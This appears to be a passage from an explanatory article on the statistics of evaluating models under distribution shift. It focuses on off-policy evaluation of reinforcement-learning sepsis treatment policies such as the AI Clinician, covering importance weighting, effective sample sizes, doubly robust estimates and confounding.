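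where λ sets how much the predictions count. Suppose the model is right on 76 of 100 labelled target images, and its average confidence is 90% on those images and 91% on 10,000 unlabelled ones. With λ = 1 the estimate is 0.91 + (0.76 − 0.90), or 77%. The confidence is 14 points too high, but the labelled images measure this error and the formula subtracts it. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

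The best λ multiplies the variance from the labels alone by

1 − ρ² · U/(U + L),

where ρ is the correlation between g and z, L is the number of labelled cases and U the number of unlabelled ones. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled images, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the standard error from 4.2 to 3.0 points, equivalent to having 194 labels. The gain is often smaller. A prediction that gives every day image a 95% chance and every night image a 60% chance, both exactly right, has a correlation of only 0.42 with the results. It makes 100 labels worth about 121, because the time of day says little about which individual images the model will get wrong.

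*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI-generated labels, which reduces the need for human labels while keeping the estimates unbiased. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts the approach with methods that treat synthetic and real labels as interchangeable. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels to collect, and warns that treating predictions as true labels leads researchers to collect too few. When the predictions are uninformative, the formulas give the same sample sizes as ordinary statistics.

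An evaluator can still use an old test set to train a predictor of the model's mistakes and supply that predictor as g. If the shift makes the predictor inaccurate, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

The labelled cases must be a random sample from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. Unweighted source cases don't meet this requirement, and neither do target cases chosen because they were easy to label. Labels can also come too late to be useful. Deaths from prostate cancer, for example, may take years to record, and by then the patients and their treatment may have changed again.

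## A treatment policy for sepsis: when thousands of patient records shrink to a few

If a program recommends treatments that differ from current practice, an evaluator has no target cases to label yet, because no hospital has records of patients who received those treatments. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under them by reweighting the records of patients whom doctors treated in the usual way.

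The AI Clinician, a well-known example, recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They split as much as 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' measurements into 750 states. At each step the program chooses one of 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned which choices led to the best survival, excluding those doctors had rarely made.

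The researchers trained 500 versions of the policy, chose one using held-out Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Survival scored +100 and death −100, with a discount of 1% per time step. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. Over a typical stay of 14 steps, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 2%, or about 8% if the discount is ignored. The actual death rate in the test data was 16.4%, so the estimate implies that the AI Clinician would prevent most of those deaths.

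### One ratio for each decision

The estimate of 84.5 is a self-normalised, importance-weighted average in which a patient's whole record takes the place of a single input. Let b(a|s) be the probability that doctors choose treatment a in state s, and e(a|s) the probability that the policy does. The probability of a record under the doctors is

p(s₁) · b(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · b(a₂|s₂) · …

Under the policy, e replaces b and everything else stays the same. Dividing one by the other cancels the terms that describe how patients respond, and leaves the weight

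w = [e(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] · [e(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂)] · …

The source distribution is patients as doctors treat them, and the target distribution is the same patients as the policy would treat them. Reweighting still requires both conditions. Patients with the same recorded state and treatment must do equally well on average regardless of who chose the treatment, and doctors must sometimes choose each treatment that the policy recommends.

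If the policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, e is always 1 or 0. A patient then has a nonzero weight only if the doctors made the recommended choice at every step. Suppose they do so half the time, independently, over ten decisions. The chance of a complete match is 1 in 1,024, so about 3 of 3,000 patients have a nonzero weight, which is 1,024 for each of them.

Assuming that doctors match the policy half the time overstates the rate for the AI Clinician. In the test data, doctors' doses were close to its recommendations 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% for fluids, so both were close at most 36% of the time. If matches were independent, about three of the 79,073 patients would match for ten steps in a row at that rate. But matches are not independent, since a stable patient who needs neither drug may match at every step. More patients therefore keep some weight than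 this calculation suggests, but those patients are less typical.

Evaluators also have to estimate from the records how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that neural networks could give badly calibrated probabilities on medical data, and that a simpler method based on similar past cases gave better estimates. Small errors matter because the ratios are multiplied across steps. If every ratio is 10% too high, the weight after 13 steps is about 3.5 times its correct value.

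### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues counted how many patients keep a nonzero weight. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also worked on the AI Clinician. The team built a similar policy from the same Boston database, again with 750 states and 25 treatments, and tested it on 50 random splits of the data.

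| Policy | Patients with any weight, out of 3,855 | Their average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 steps |
| Doctors' most common choice in each state | 167 | 6 steps |

The average stay in the full data was 13 steps. Patients with short stays are over-represented among those kept, because each extra decision is another chance for the actual treatment to differ from the policy's. Even the policy closest to current practice kept only 4% of patients.

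The researchers call these counts effective sample sizes, but the usual formula would give lower numbers unless all the remaining weights were equal. At the 21% death rate in this data, even 25 equally weighted patients would give a standard error of 8 percentage points.

The importance-weighted estimates were useless, often lying many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Self-normalising kept them in range, but a policy of never giving either drug scored highest on one of the self-normalised estimates. That estimate used only patients whom doctors had left untreated, and they were less ill to begin with.

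As further evidence for its policy, the AI Clinician paper reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy and for policies of random treatment and no treatment. Doctors give sicker patients larger doses, and most recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones given, so the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommended ones were mostly the sickest. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

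In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), some of the same researchers advise readers of such studies to ask how many patients the estimate actually uses. They conclude that old records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because the estimate can use more patients when the policy is close to what doctors already do.

### The dispute over giving no drugs

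In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a similar warning sign in the AI Clinician's own results. Giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions. They argued that the weighting drops difficult cases. If a very ill patient dies despite treatment that the policy would not have given, the death counts against the doctors but hardly at all against the policy.

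This error can occur even with a single treatment decision, as in a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 700 mildly ill and 300 severely ill. Of the mildly ill, 5% die whether or not they are treated, and doctors leave half of them untreated. Of the severely ill, 40% die with treatment and 90% without, and doctors leave only one in a thousand untreated. The death rate is 15.5% under the doctors' decisions and would be 30.5% if nobody were treated.

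About 74% of such data sets contain no severely ill patient who went untreated. In those data sets, the self-normalised estimate of the death rate under no treatment comes entirely from mildly ill patients and is about 5%. A policy that would double deaths therefore appears to cut them by two-thirds. As in the missed-input example, only the average weight, here about 0.7, would reveal the problem.

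Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs uses only the healthiest patients, but said that this doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the estimates for the two policies rely on different patients, but not that the AI Clinician's patients are typical. Checking that would require knowing how many there are and what their characteristics are.

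The reply also says that the AI Clinician avoids rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' choices matched its recommendation. That may be enough to evaluate one decision, but with a 5% chance of a match at each decision, only one patient in 8,000 would match on all of the first three.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the AI Clinician and showed a patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This evidence is weaker because, as Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected, it judges their system by one patient and a different model. Jeter and colleagues used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept that needed prospective testing before any clinical use.

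### Softer policies and weights for each step

A common fix is to soften the policy so that it sometimes chooses a treatment other than the one it recommends, which lets every patient keep some weight. In the original evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues gave the recommended treatment a probability of 99% and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 treatments.

The table shows how softening changes the effective sample size in the example of 3,000 patients and ten decisions. Doctors in this example make the recommended choice half the time and are otherwise equally likely to choose any of the other 24 treatments.

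| Policy being evaluated | Effective patients |
|---|---|
| Always the recommended treatment | 2.9 |
| Recommended 99% of the time, any other 1% | 3.6 |
| 90% recommended, 10% the doctors' usual mix | 7.9 |
| 50% recommended, 50% the doctors' usual mix | 322 |

Softening by 1% hardly helps, because a single disagreement still cuts a patient's weight to about a hundredth of what a match would give. The last policy has a useful effective sample size, but it is a different policy that gives the recommended treatment only 75% of the time. Evaluating it is reasonable if doctors would override the program that often.

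Per-decision weights help when outcomes arrive gradually. A reward at the third step depends only on the first three decisions, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. In the example, the weight's second moment is 8 after three decisions and 1,024 after ten. But in sepsis the outcome that matters is survival, which appears in the records only at the end. Its weight needs every ratio, so per-decision weights help little.

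### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For one decision, let q(s,a) be the predicted outcome for a patient in state s who gets treatment a. The average prediction under the policy is

M(s) = Σₐ e(a|s) · q(s,a).

Averaging M(s) over the patients already gives an estimate, but it inherits any error in the model. The doubly robust estimate corrects it with the outcomes that patients actually had, r:

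(1/n) · Σᵢ { M(sᵢ) + [e(aᵢ|sᵢ)/b(aᵢ|sᵢ)] · [rᵢ − q(sᵢ,aᵢ)] }.

To see why this works, let m(s,a) be the true average outcome. Doctors choose treatment a with probability b(a|s), so the average correction in state s is

Σₐ b(a|s) · [e(a|s)/b(a|s)] · [m(s,a) − q(s,a)]

= Σₐ e(a|s) · m(s,a) − M(s).

Adding M(s) leaves the policy's true average outcome, however poor the model is. If the model is right instead, m(s,a) − q(s,a) is zero and the correction averages zero, even if the weights are wrong. If b̂ is the estimate of the doctors' probabilities, the remaining bias in state s is

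Σₐ e(a|s) · [b(a|s)/b̂(a|s) − 1] · [m(s,a) − q(s,a)].

The bias of a doubly robust estimate is the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the predictions. If the weights are 10% too high and the predictions are 5 points off, the bias is only half a point. Doubly robust estimates are therefore a real improvement when doctors use all the relevant treatments reasonably often.

They can't supply missing patients. In the example of the 1,000 patients, suppose all the severely ill patients in the model's training data were treated, and 40% of them died. The model then predicts a 40% death rate for untreated severely ill patients too, but the true rate is 90%. Its predictions for the mildly ill are right. Ignoring chance variation among the mildly ill, the estimated death rate without treatment depends on whether the data happen to include an untreated, severely ill patient.

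| Untreated, severely ill patients in the data | Estimated death rate |
|---|---|
| None (74% of data sets) | 15.5% |
| One, who died | 75.5% |
| One, who survived | −24.5% |

The average estimate over all possible data sets is the correct 30.5%, but hardly any single data set gives an estimate close to it. Usually the data set has no untreated patients from which to calculate a correction, so the estimate is just the model's prediction. That prediction is better than the 5% from self-normalised weighting, but it still makes giving no treatment look as safe as the doctors' care. When there is one untreated patient, their weight of 1,000 moves the estimate by 40 or 60 percentage points.

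Even a perfect model can't predict exactly who will die. In the ten-decision example, suppose 20% of patients die whatever their treatment, and the model knows this. If the method treats the whole course of treatment as one decision, the standard error of the estimated death rate is √(1,024 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 3,000), or 23 percentage points, compared with 26 without the model. Versions of the method for longer treatments make a correction after every step, so they can use later measurements to predict the outcome better, but the last corrections are still multiplied by the full product of ratios.

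Gottesman and colleagues found that a self-normalised doubly robust estimator gave their learned policy a higher value than the doctors' policy. The advantage disappeared when they used weights without a model. They attribute some of the advantage to the model, which alone gave the policy a value of about 70. In their data, even a policy under which nobody died would have a value of only about 50 unless it also shortened stays.

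### Reasons that the records leave out

Having too few effective patients makes an estimate unstable. Unrecorded reasons for treatment cause a different error, which adding more patients does not remove. For example, doctors may choose a treatment because of how a patient looks or what a relative says, without either being recorded in the database.

Suppose half the patients with the same recorded state are sicker than their records show. Of these, 40% die, compared with 10% of the others. Treatment changes neither rate. Doctors notice who is sicker and treat 80% of them, but only 20% of the others. Overall they treat half the patients, so an evaluator who sees only the records gives a weight of 2 to every patient whose treatment matches the policy.

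| Policy | Estimated death rate | True death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 34% | 25% |
| Treat no one | 16% | 25% |

The effective sample size is an excellent half of the number of patients. With a million patients, the estimates would still be 34% and 16%, with tiny standard errors. A doubly robust estimate would have the same bias, because its model and weights use the same incomplete records. The 2019 guidelines by Gottesman and colleagues treat access to everything that influenced the doctors as a separate question from sample size.

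Illness can bias an evaluation even when the records describe it well. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied clot-preventing drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. Each patient had only two decisions, but the effective sample size was still 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts outcomes under a policy without using weights.

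In one version of this evaluation, the policy showed a small gain of 0.0101 over the doctors (p = 0.0002). Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the part predicted by their condition on admission. The gain fell to 0.0025, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Rhee estimates that the adjustment may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but the gain fell by three-quarters. An evaluator can adjust only for signs of illness that someone recorded.

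### Sepsis policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of sepsis policies report effective sample sizes more openly, but the sizes are often still very low. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 18,377 stays from the Boston database, about 2,750 of them for testing. They softened the policies by 10%, capped the weights, and compared policies that made a decision every one, two, four or eight hours. The table shows policies tested at the same interval they were trained on.

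| Hours between decisions | Effective patients | Estimated survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% |
| 4 | 162 | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% |
| 8 | 306 | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% |

Survival under the doctors was 94.1%, which lies inside every interval, so these estimates don't show that any of the four policies is better than the doctors' treatment. The effective sample size rises down the table because fewer decisions mean fewer ratios to multiply. It would be lower without the cap on the weights. For ten decisions the cap is about 38, while each matching patient in the earlier example has a weight of 1,024.

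Sun and Tang also found that candidate policies with very small effective sample sizes had estimated survival close to 100%. When 94% of patients survive, there is about a 50% chance that ten typical patients will all survive. A researcher who picks the highest estimate from many candidates will tend to pick one based on a few patients who happened to survive. Sun and Tang guarded against this by setting a minimum effective sample size, but they had to choose the cut-offs by hand.

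A study from November 2026 shows that a doubly robust estimate may depend little on the patient records. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses. The model proposes eight treatments, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On 500 test patients, with survival scored as 1 and death as −1 before discounting, the policy had an estimated value of 0.881, which was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300).

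The effective sample size was 1.9 patients, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The evaluation also capped 47% of the individual ratios. Even before allowing for the discount, a value of 0.881 implies a death rate of about 6%, compared with 15.2% among the test patients. The interval doesn't account for errors in the fitted outcome model, which supplies much of the estimate when so few patients have substantial weight.

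Pei and colleagues report these problems themselves and give more weight to the agreement between the doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation. That agreement is limited support because both use the same outcome predictions. Results for other policies in the study show the problems more clearly. One policy had an estimated value of 1.136, above the maximum possible value of 1. Another imitated the doctors, yet its effective sample size was 2.5 and its doubly robust value was −0.48, which would mean that most patients died. Small differences between its treatment probabilities and those estimated for the doctors had multiplied over the stay. Pei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of another hospital treatment in which the effective sample size was 3.3 out of 2,531.

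Evaluation is also harder when early discharge cuts patient records short. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) evaluates sepsis policies on such records. One of its methods weights patients by the inverse of their estimated chance of having complete data, which adds another set of weights to estimate.

For 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, Pei and colleagues blended each policy with the local doctors' usual choices until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size passed a minimum. In a comparison that used a small neural network in place of the language model, the effective sample size was at least 97 in every group of about 190 test patients. Picking treatments by predicted outcome changed the doubly robust value by 0.010, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.062. The blended policies were much easier to evaluate, partly because they differed less from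 what the doctors already did.
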